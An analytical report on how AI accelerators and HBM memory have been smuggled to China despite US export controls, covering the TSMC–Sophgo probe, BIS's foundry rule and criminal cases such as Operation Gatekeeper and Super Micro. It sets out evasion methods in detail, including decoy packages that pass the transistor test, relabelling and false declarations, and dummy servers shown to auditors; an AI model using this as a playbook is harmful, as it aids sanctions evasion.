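On 8 April 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (published in Claims Journal as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). Reuters also reported that the US government had taken no public action against the company. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions.

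Some later accounts treated the fine as a fact, though none had been announced. SemiAnalysis wrote a week afterwards that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion" and called this only twice TSMC's profit, which implies a profit of $500 million. But $500 million was SemiAnalysis's estimate of what the wafers cost, so TSMC's profit would have been smaller. The Tom's Hardware headline could also suggest that a fine was certain, though the article says no official action had been taken.

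The $1 billion is exactly twice SemiAnalysis's estimate for the wafers. Someone could have calculated one figure from the other, so the exact ratio doesn't necessarily confirm either.

The Commerce Department normally begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. After the Reuters report, Taiwan's economy minister said his ministry had received no information about a fine.

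TSMC had evidently not paid a $1 billion penalty by February 2026, when BIS (2026) called a $252 million settlement with the American equipment maker Applied Materials its second-highest penalty ever. The highest was presumably the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for supplying Huawei. In August 2026 Moolenaar still described the TSMC penalty as "potential". As of December 2026, BIS does not appear to have announced a charge, fine or settlement in the TSMC case.

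Huawei may also have kept some access to TSMC. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting wafers through another company, but said it could not verify this. By September it believed that Huawei was using shell companies to get TSMC to make networking chips and a data-centre processor. It published no teardown of either product comparable to the evidence in the Sophgo case. In his letter, Moolenaar says that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, but he does not name them.

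### The rule BIS wrote in response

Before the Sophgo case, a contract chipmaker, or foundry, depended heavily on what its customers told it. In October 2023 BIS had warned foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a licence. BIS later concluded that this test was too weak, because a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into a more powerful package that the foundry never saw.

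The foundry rule of January 2025 reverses the starting point with the presumption that modern processor dies are controlled AI chips, designed or marketed for data centres. A foundry or packaging house needs a licence to send such a die anywhere in the world, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

- **The designer.** BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the company counts as "authorized". The first approved list had 33 names, including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm.
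- **The foundry's own count.** The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **A packaging house's count.** A packaging house on BIS's approved list confirms the same thing.

BIS chose these tests because the companies involved can check them. A foundry knows which process it used and can determine the transistor count with the packaging house, so it doesn't have to rely on the customer's claim about how fast the chip will run.

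The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's orders. Sophgo is a Chinese company, so it could not have been an approved or authorized designer. The transistor count would also have been a problem. If a 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a large AI die of 500 square millimetres would have 45 billion, which is below the old warning level but well above the new limit.

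One concern is that Chinese-owned firms in Southeast Asia could split an AI chip into parts with fewer transistors and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. The rule counts the transistors in the whole package for this reason, but that works only if the packaging company accurately reports what it assembled.

It has also been unclear whether the rule was fully in force. The worldwide licence requirement came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In a July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, argued that this decision had removed the licence requirement that the foundry rule depended on. Moolenaar thought the rule still applied and asked BIS to confirm that it did. He added that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed it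 throughout.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the foundry presumption and made it harder for some designers to overcome. BIS evidently regards the presumption as still in force.

### Would the rule have caught a 16-nanometre decoy?

The presumption covered the 16-nanometre die in Faraday's alleged packages, but Faraday and its suppliers would have had several easy ways to overcome it.

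| Way to overcome the presumption | Sophgo's 7-nanometre AI die | Faraday's alleged 16-nanometre decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized designer | No, because Sophgo is Chinese | Probably, because Faraday is Taiwanese |
| Fewer than 30 billion transistors, confirmed by the foundry | Probably not | Yes, if the foundry had done the packaging |
| Fewer than 30 billion transistors, confirmed by an approved packaging house | Probably not | Probably, because SPIL's parent company is on the list |

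BIS did not name Faraday among the first approved designers, but Faraday could have been an authorized designer. Any designer headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States could have that status if it was not located in China and had no Chinese parent. It also had to agree to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passed on to BIS.

The limit of 30 billion transistors would not have been an obstacle either. If a 16-nanometre process fits about 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, a cheap die of 100 square millimetres would have about 3 billion. A die with 30 billion would have to measure 1,000 square millimetres, which is larger than standard chipmaking machines can print in one piece. SPIL's parent, ASE, was on the first list of approved packaging houses, but SPIL would have needed BIS to accept that the listing covered ASE's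 subsidiaries.

Attaching HBM would not have changed this result. HBM only excludes a package from the later increases in the transistor limit that ArentFox Schiff described, so the package's limit stays at 30 billion. This makes it harder to pass off a powerful accelerator as a weaker one, but the rule does not limit the memory itself.

BIS wrote the rule for customers like Sophgo, who order a powerful processor and have to hide what it is. A company ordering a decoy can describe its processor truthfully because the processor is weak. It has to hide its plan to remove the memory, which can't be detected from the manufacturing process or the number of transistors. A 16-nanometre die was therefore a less risky choice for a decoy than it would seem from the presumption alone.

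Companies did not have to comply with the presumption until 31 January 2025, so it did not bind anyone who shipped packages earlier that month. The presumption applies to foundries and packaging houses, so if Faraday exported the finished packages itself, it would have classified them under the ordinary performance tests, which a cheap processor passes.

The reporting requirement might have been more useful. A foundry that makes presumed AI chips for an authorized designer must tell BIS every quarter who designed them and how many it sold. It must also complete a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a buyer who seems to be overpaying or a freight company named as the final destination. The first reports were due by 31 May 2025. If the foundry relied on Faraday's authorized status, it should have sent BIS a count of the dies it sold from 31 January to the end of April. A sudden large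 order for a cheap processor could have prompted questions, although the count would not have shown that anyone planned to remove the memory.

The smuggler described in November 2026 may have had the same options. If his firm is headquartered in South Korea or Taiwan and has no Chinese parent, it could be an authorized designer without applying to BIS. This was due to end in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer stays authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from the application. The application requires details of the company's ownership, which he might not want to give. He could instead use an approved packaging house and rely on the transistor-count test, which a processor too weak for any data centre should pass easily.

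## How were accelerators relabelled and misdeclared to leave the United States?

Sophgo's orders appear to have succeeded because TSMC saw an acceptable customer with a plausible product. Smugglers who buy finished accelerators in the United States also need an acceptable customer, but they must then get the goods out of the country. US exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment that is worth $2,500 or more or needs a licence, so a smuggler has to lie about the goods, their destination or both.

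The most detailed public record of such false labels and declarations comes from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation the US Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025. By then, a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors had charged two other men. The court documents quote many of the alleged smugglers' messages to each other.

### What Alan Hsu and Hao Global admitted

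Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025, and falsified the shipping papers. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to help fund the scheme.

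Most of the $160 million of hardware probably never reached China. Covering Katy News, a local Texas news site, reports from court documents that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips and paid $53 million. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth got through. A summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), instead describes the full amount as smuggled out of the United States.

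According to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, the orders covered more than 7,000 accelerators, so the average price was about $23,000. At that price, $53 million would buy about 2,300, or a third of the total.

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, when it began ordering some of the most advanced processors from a vacant office suite. The Wire China, a news magazine that covers Chinese business, identified the supplier as Lenovo, the computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Hao Global first bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight accelerators, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

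Hsu travelled to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect the boards. A courier then took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong, labelled "Computer Servers" in the paperwork. The label was nearly accurate, since baseboards go into servers, and it drew less attention to them. Servers with these accelerators also needed a licence, however.

### The $55.6 million order from Lenovo

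Hsu's next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu said the user was an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo did not need an export licence to sell to a customer in the United States or Thailand, so neither story required a licence application.

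On paper, one individual owns Fortune Global, but The Wire China found signs that Shengda, a data-centre logistics company in Shenzhen, controls it. Someone had used a Shengda email address to set up Fortune Global's website, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Shengda did not respond to The Wire China's questions, but Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English website went offline after the magazine emailed Shengda.

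Lenovo and Hsu agreed to split the order into three parts. The first was 32 baseboards, worth about $5.9 million at the order's average price. BIS agents stopped the baseboards in Atlanta on 24 February 2025 and found that the shipping information misclassified them. The Wire China and CyberScoop both describe the goods as baseboards, 32 of which hold up to 256 accelerators, while Covering Katy News reports 32 chips.

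Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York. According to O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, another load left the supplier on 14 March and reached one of these warehouses the next day. O'Neill does not say which order it came from, though the date is consistent with a second part of the $55.6 million purchase.

Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have checked its customer more carefully. The question is fair because a company with no recent business had ordered more than $66 million of accelerators within about four months.

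Nvidia's response focused on used equipment. According to Axios' *DOJ* (2025), a spokesperson said that millions of controlled processors were in service and that Nvidia would keep working to prevent "second-hand smuggling". That concern may apply to older models, but Hsu bought his baseboards from a major Nvidia partner.

### Fanyue Gong and the SANDKYAN labels

O'Neill's statement concerns Fanyue Gong, also known as Tom, a Chinese citizen who owns a small technology company in Brooklyn. Prosecutors accuse him of hiring workers to disguise Nvidia products before export. Chinese customers or their agents had allegedly obtained the products through front buyers, and a Chinese logistics company then arranged for "engineers" to visit warehouses, supposedly to "test and inspect" them. O'Neill says the engineers were there to change the labels.

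Gong allegedly assigned the relabelling work in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 29 April 2025 he announced a 60-unit job, apparently baseboards, and by that evening someone had reported that all 60 were finished. A user called "4.32" asked for measurements so that the new labels would cover both the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. The new labels carried the brand name SANDKYAN. O'Neill could find no company by that name and believes it was made up.

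An undercover agent visited a warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey, on 12 May and watched two workers replace the labels. When he asked one of them why, the man said it was for "export purposes" and that the products had no faults. By the next day, labels on the outside of the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan, and someone had taped over the original anti-tampering seals.

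The labels matched the export declarations. From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company declared "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards" for export to an air freight facility near Toronto airport. It stated that they needed no licence and left the control-list code blank. The declarations named a Colorado company as the American party to the sale, but agents who went to its address found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company.

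A false declaration alone would fail if an officer opened a box and saw Nvidia's name. The new labels would make the contents appear to match the paperwork in a quick check, but they would be less likely to fool someone who could recognize a board with eight large processors.

The evidence that workers disguised Nvidia products in Secaucus is very strong, because an agent saw them do it and BIS detained the goods. The evidence about earlier shipments is less direct. Agents found a March bill of lading for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" addressed to the Hong Kong logistics company. They had not opened those boxes, but concluded from the description that the pieces were Nvidia accelerators.

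Prosecutors also have to prove that Gong knew the goods would be exported illegally. The messages O'Neill quotes from him are mostly about times, places and quantities. One worker said Gong never explained the job's purpose, although the worker suspected it was "not a good thing". But Gong belonged to a chat whose name combined the Hong Kong company's name with "New York Equipment Label Changing Service". This would make it hard for him to argue that he thought he was arranging product tests for an American customer.

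### Benlin Yuan and the $1 million inspection

Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company. The Wire China identifies the subsidiary as Asiacom Americas. Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the sworn statement of another BIS agent, alleges that Yuan joined the conspiracy on about 21 May 2025, eight days after BIS detained the goods. Prosecutors do not accuse him of relabelling them in New Jersey.

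The alleged smugglers did not know that BIS had the goods and thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One of them offered the agent $1 million to return the goods but wanted an inspection before paying, so Yuan allegedly helped to arrange six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company. Another member of their group chat asked Yuan to make sure that the inspectors did not mention China or say where the goods were going, and Yuan replied, "Alright."

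Fox's account doesn't support Arnold & Porter's description of these as "sham inspections" meant to mislead US authorities. The inspectors opened the boxes on 27 May and compared the contents with a list that included 91 H200 baseboards, which would hold 728 accelerators. They were checking that the buyer would get what it was about to pay for. After they finished, someone wired the $1 million to an account that the US government had set up. Three lorries came for the goods the next morning, and BIS agents openly detained the goods, which BIS valued at about $30.3 million.

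Yuan's colleagues then discussed what to tell BIS. One document raised the option of making Yuan's company the buyer and filling in the missing contracts and invoices afterwards. It described another Colorado company in the paperwork as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS", and suggested building the shell a simple website.

Yuan's messages are more ambiguous. He asked for a quick response to the authorities "based on the facts", and later warned that manipulating the documents would be "quite obvious". His lawyers could present these messages as objections to lying. Prosecutors could answer that he was only worried about getting caught, and his agreement to keep China out of conversations with the inspectors supports that reading.

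Fox also describes a separate shipment of 85 older A100 accelerators, worth about $663,000, which Yuan's company stored in its Virginia office. An employee who was helping the investigators removed the Nvidia labels. The employee said Yuan did not want anyone to add fake labels because they would look suspicious.

Agents found the pallet at a New Jersey warehouse with labels reading "Contactor controllers" and papers for a customer in Germany. Someone had added the labels after the goods left the office. A few days after the agents' visit, new papers listed the goods as "PCIE Modules", a broad term for plug-in computer parts, and the destination as Taiwan. BIS stopped the shipment and opened all 26 boxes.

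### Pleas and trial dates

Gong and Yuan both pleaded not guilty. Their trial in Houston was due to begin on 15 June 2026, but the defence had asked for White House records about Donald Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. That decision was announced on the same day as Gatekeeper. Defence lawyers argued that the records might help prove their client innocent. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the government to produce them and indicated that he might dismiss the case if it did not, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

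Hoyt withdrew that order on 15 June in a ruling that also delayed the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported. The prosecution's answer to the defence is that nobody had licensed these exports in 2025, and a later change of policy doesn't make an earlier shipment legal. The change may still help the defence, because jurors could wonder why the government calls the chips a danger to national security while allowing their sale.

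| Defendant | Main accusation | Plea | Maximum prison term | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hsu | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | Guilty | 10 years for smuggling, 5 for the export offence | Sentencing date was 18 February 2026; no sentence appears to be public |
| Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | Guilty | None; a fine of up to twice the gross gain | No sentence appears to be public |
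| Fanyue Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle goods | Not guilty | 10 years | No new trial date or verdict appears to be public |
| Benlin Yuan | Conspiracy to violate export control law | Not guilty | 20 years | No new trial date or verdict appears to be public |

Hsu has agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten his sentence. His cooperation could also explain a delay in sentencing, since courts often wait until a cooperating defendant has testified.

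### ALX Solutions and later cases

Earlier in 2025, US prosecutors had described a simpler false declaration in a case against two people connected with ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. According to Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China's AI Factories*, the company appeared weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules in late 2022. Over the next twenty months it exported 21 shipments, often through Singapore or Malaysia, and declared the goods as ordinary video cards that needed no licence.

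The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* names the defendants as Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang. Prosecutors accuse them of sending hundreds of H100s to China between October 2022 and July 2025. Both articles describe accusations, not a conviction.

"Video card" is a more plausible false description than "adapter" because Nvidia makes both gaming cards and AI accelerators, and some of each plug into a computer in much the same way. An officer who opened a box would expect to see Nvidia's name, so the exporter would not need to replace any labels. However, the model number would identify the product as an accelerator.

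In a larger California case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. A prosecutor said Lui used "false paperwork and shipments through third countries" (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, identifies those countries as Malaysia and Singapore. The alleged value of Lui's shipments is about six times that of the goods prosecutors believe Hsu got into China.

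In another case, prosecutors say conspirators used labels to deceive inspectors after servers made by the American company Super Micro had left the United States. The servers went to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that a recording from December 2025 shows Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. The US Commerce Department was due to inspect the equipment the next day.

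Unlike the SANDKYAN labels, which hid what the goods were, the new stickers were presumably meant to make dummy servers pass as the missing ones. Prosecutors say the conspirators had already shown an auditor other non-working dummies after sending the real servers to China. Sun has pleaded guilty (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*) and is due for sentencing in September 2027. A Super Micro co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.

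### Chips hidden in clothing and cargo

Customs officers in mainland China and Hong Kong have also caught people hiding computer parts. In 2022, officers at Zhuhai stopped a woman arriving from Macau with about 200 processors inside a fake pregnancy belly. In 2023, Hong Kong customs found about 70 graphics cards in a shipment of live lobsters.

The American AI company Anthropic mentioned both methods in April 2025, when it argued for stronger export controls. Nvidia dismissed them as "tall tales" and said smugglers could not move large, heavy and sensitive electronics that way. Both had a commercial interest in the argument, since Nvidia wanted to sell more chips abroad and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

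The seizures are poor evidence about the trade in accelerators, because the woman was carrying ordinary computer processors and people also smuggle electronics into mainland China to avoid tax. The Gatekeeper goods fit Nvidia's description much better, since they filled dozens of pallets and needed three lorries. But Nvidia's point about size does not show that smuggling is rare, because Hsu sent his baseboards by air freight.

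Hand-carrying is more practical for memory, as in the scheme reported in November 2026, than for accelerators. An HBM stack is about the size of a fingernail, but a baseboard with eight accelerators is too big to hide under a coat.

### Why a decoy package is harder to prosecute

The exporters in the Gatekeeper case lied about what was in the box, which an investigator can prove by opening it and peeling back a label. A decoy package would pass that inspection because it is declared as a processor and does contain one. Any dispute would be about the "dominant function" test, not the description of the goods.

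The place of export also affects which US laws apply. The law against false export declarations covers information that exporters file with the US government, and the smuggling law used against Gong covers goods sent from the United States. The smuggling law also applies to people who help to hide or move goods before export, so prosecutors could charge Gong over work in a New Jersey warehouse. Decoy packages are sent from Asia, so they never pass through the American declaration system.

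The main remaining law is the Export Control Reform Act, which prosecutors used against Yuan and which also covers shipments between foreign countries. But prosecutors would have to show that the goods needed a licence and that the defendant knowingly broke the rules. The SANDKYAN labels, unlike truthful labels on decoys, are useful evidence of that knowledge because an honest exporter has no obvious reason to invent a brand and cover up Nvidia's.

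Someone who smuggles HBM inside decoy processors might still have to lie to suppliers. Hsu told Lenovo that his baseboards were for users in the United States and Thailand. A chip designer who told a memory maker that HBM was for a server processor, while planning for a workshop to remove it, would also be misstating its use. Investigators would have more trouble exposing him than they had with Hsu. In New Jersey, a logistics company representative had seen the Nvidia boxes and could tell agents when the next pallets were due. Someone moving decoy packages would have little reason to suspect anything, because they would see only processors with the right labels and papers.

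## How did accelerators reach China through third countries?

The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly disguised accelerators before they left the United States. Smugglers who ordered Nvidia servers through Southeast Asia lied about who would use them. They had less need for disguises, because until November 2026 an exporter could ship the servers to most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand without a licence.

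Usually, a company in one of these countries buys the servers, or a front company claims to be buying them on its behalf. The server maker is told that the company is the end user, meaning that it will run the machines itself. Everything else in the paperwork for this shipment can be accurate. After the servers arrive, a logistics firm repacks them and sends them to China. US rules require a licence for this re-export, but American customs officers never see the shipment.

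*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a version of this method in which the buyer named in the paperwork never takes delivery. In the largest American case, however, prosecutors say the named buyer did receive the servers. A real delivery makes the scheme harder to detect because the seller's shipping records show nothing wrong.

The main problem for a buyer who has smuggled servers to China is passing later inspections. Server makers audit big customers, and BIS officers sometimes visit to check that goods are still where they should be. The buyer has to keep these visitors away or show them something in place of the servers.

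### The Singapore fraud case

In an early prosecution over this route, Singapore charged two Singaporeans, Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, and a Chinese citizen, Li Ming, with fraud on 27 February 2025. Prosecutors accuse Woon and Wei of misleading server suppliers in 2024 about who would end up with the equipment. Li allegedly told a supplier in 2023 that a Singapore company would use the servers itself. Prosecutors put the value of the transactions at about $390 million.

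K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's minister for law and home affairs, said in March 2025 that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them to Malaysia. He said that the servers might have contained Nvidia chips, but that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The $390 million is therefore the value of the servers that the men allegedly obtained by lying, not an estimate of what reached China.

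Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but lying to a supplier to get goods can be fraud under its own law. Prosecutors have to prove what the men told the suppliers and that they knew it was false, but they don't have to trace each server to a Chinese data centre. The same approach might work against a decoy's designer who lied to a memory maker in a country with a similar law.

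The fraud case may not be the only one of its kind in Singapore. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reported in May that two official Nvidia partners headquartered in Singapore had drawn government scrutiny over alleged trade violations. As of December 2026, no verdict in the fraud case appears to be public.

### The Florida property company

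The Florida case involves much less hardware, but the charges give more detail about where it went. In November 2025, federal agents arrested Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the group used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company owned by Ho and Li, to buy Nvidia accelerators and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company had never taken part in a property deal. Raymond allegedly supplied accelerators through his electronics company in Alabama.

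The indictment describes four exports, two of which succeeded:

| Export | Hardware | Alleged result |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 400 A100 accelerators | Reached China between October 2024 and January 2025 |
| Third and fourth | 10 Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 H200 accelerators | Law enforcement stopped them |

According to the indictment, the group received more than $3.89 million from China, a plausible sum for the hardware that got through. The 85 A100s in the Gatekeeper case were worth about $663,000, or $7,800 each. At that price, 400 A100s would cost about $3.1 million. The rest could have been profit or partial payment for the other two exports.

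Prosecutors accuse the defendants of writing fake contracts, falsifying paperwork and lying about the destination. The evidence is probably strongest for the two exports that agents stopped. The government is seeking to confiscate the 50 H200s, so it can presumably show them to a jury. For the 400 A100s, it will have to rely more on payments, messages and shipping records.

Fortune (2025) could not get a comment from any of the four defendants. Corvex, an AI computing company that had been about to hire Raymond, told the magazine it had no part in the alleged activities and had withdrawn its job offer.

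The Florida case appears to be unresolved. On 30 November 2026, Faisal counted eleven defendants and two guilty pleas across four federal cases. These seem to be the Florida case, Gatekeeper, the Super Micro case and the charges against Greg Lui in California. The two pleas came from Alan Hsu in Gatekeeper and Willy Sun in the Super Micro case, so probably no defendant in the Florida case had pleaded guilty by then.

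### An order for 750 servers in the name of a Thai company

In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that three people, Zheng, Kelly and English, began working together in about May 2023 to get servers from a California company and send them to China through Thailand, naming Thai companies as the purchasers. In October 2023, English allegedly claimed to act for one of these companies and ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, including 600 that contained a controlled chip.

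The $170 million was the value of an order, so it does not show that hardware worth that much reached China. Bloomberg referred to a "thwarted" scheme through Thailand that US prosecutors had revealed in March 2026, which seems to be this one. Filling such a large order without questions would also have been risky, because the person who placed it apparently had no real authority to act for the company.

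### The Super Micro case

By far the largest prosecution also became public in March 2026. It involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's accelerators. Federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

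The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme that started inside Super Micro, the company selling the servers. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own site in Taiwan. They then went to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

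In the Gatekeeper case, Hsu had to deceive Lenovo's compliance staff from outside the company, but the people accused of deceiving Super Micro's compliance staff included a member of its board. If the allegations are true, the accused knew what the staff would ask about a large order and could argue for its approval.

#### How much hardware reached China

According to the indictment, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Most coverage calls this a $2.5 billion smuggling case, but the only amount prosecutors specifically say went to China is at least $510 million, all of it between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say the whole scheme sent "massive quantities" there, so the true figure could be much higher than $510 million. It could also be well below $2.5 billion if Company-1 kept or resold some of the servers in Southeast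 Asia.

The press release is inconsistent about the number of machines. An FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers", while prosecutors say the defendants set up "thousands" of dummies to replace servers that had gone. The higher number fits the dollar amount better. At the Thai order's average price of $227,000, $510 million would buy about 2,250 servers. Prices vary with the accelerators inside, but fewer than 1,000 servers would have to average more than $510,000 each to reach that total.

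#### The audits that Company-1 survived

Super Micro's compliance team intervened over Company-1's orders three times in about ten months. Bloomberg compared the indictment with import records for OBON, a Bangkok company that Bloomberg's unnamed sources identified as Company-1. The table combines the indictment and the import records.

| Date | What happened, according to the indictment | OBON's server imports |
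|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | Company-1 brings in almost $100 million of revenue for Super Micro | Not reported |
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits Company-1 and pauses shipments | Fall steeply |
| April 2025 | Super Micro pauses shipments again, then quickly resumes them | Climb steeply in April and May |
| August 2025 | Super Micro orders another review; days later, BIS asks for a hold on all shipments | Had already slowed again |
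| December 2025 | The Commerce Department inspects the servers Company-1 says it is storing | Not reported |

The import records are useful because they don't come from the prosecutors or the defendants. The rise in April and May coincides with the weeks in which the indictment places the $510 million diversion. It also came just before a US rule requiring permits for AI chips sent to Thailand was due to take effect, though the Trump administration then abandoned the rule. The expected restriction could explain the hurry, but an honest Thai buyer would also have had a reason to order early. The records cover only imports into Thailand, so they can't show whether the servers later left.

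Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, explains how the group allegedly got through the earlier reviews. Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds removed. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped Company-1's executives manage what auditors could see. He also helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying. Auditors had an obvious reason to check this, since a company that buys thousands of servers without space to run them is probably not the end user. Company-1 also paid for one auditor's entertainment during the August 2025 visit.

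#### How the dummy servers worked

Leases could explain where the servers were supposed to be, but a visiting auditor would still expect to see servers there. The real ones were already in China, so the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas for the August 2025 audit.

A replica can pass an inspection if the inspector mainly counts machines and compares their serial numbers with the sales records. That would explain why Sun and another broker allegedly swapped the stickers before the December inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they reused some of the August dummies and repacked them in Super Micro boxes. The boxes would help explain why the machines weren't running, because new equipment in storage wouldn't need to be switched on.

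Plugging in a dummy server would have exposed it immediately, and opening the case might have too, depending on how good the replica was. But testing thousands of servers takes much longer than counting them, and a warehouse may not have enough power to do it. EconoTimes reports that one inspection involved 2,107 servers. An inspector could have tested a random few, which would have been enough to find a dummy if nearly all of them were fake.

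The evidence about the December inspection is unusually good. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and prosecutors published stills that they say show Sun and the broker at work. Prosecutors also describe encrypted messages about how many servers to order and where in China to send them. The public summaries don't make clear how explicit Liaw's own messages were, which will probably matter a great deal at his trial.

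#### OBON and Alibaba

The indictment doesn't name Company-1 or any Chinese customer. Bloomberg's sources said that Company-1 was OBON and that some of its servers allegedly went to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. These identifications are therefore weaker evidence than the charges, although the import records offer some support for the OBON identification.

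Bloomberg could not reach OBON. The phone number on its website no longer worked, nobody answered an email, and staff at its official address in Bangkok would not let a reporter in. This looks odd for a company that had supposedly bought $2.5 billion of equipment, but it does not show that OBON exported any of it.

Alibaba denied having any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers. It also said it had never used banned Nvidia chips "at our data centers". That statement does not cover the use of such chips in data centres owned by others. This is generally legal, and Bloomberg says Alibaba is known to do it.

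OBON helped launch Siam AI, a Thai cloud computing company and official Nvidia partner. Siam AI said that it was not involved in smuggling and that it imported accelerators for its own use. A person familiar with its operations told Bloomberg that OBON was one of several suppliers of its servers in Thailand. If any of the servers OBON supplied came from Super Micro, part of the $2.5 billion of hardware may have stayed in Thailand.

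#### One guilty plea and a trial in 2027

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy, Freifeld reports: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged each defendant with only the first three. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

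By pleading guilty, Sun admitted his own part in the alleged conspiracy. His plea doesn't prove that Liaw or Chang joined him, or establish how much of the $2.5 billion went to China. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, after Liaw's trial. That timing would be consistent with an agreement to testify, but no such agreement appears to be public.

Liaw, who denies the charges, will go on trial in March 2027, after a delay reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026). His lawyer had told the court that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro and that some could help the defence.

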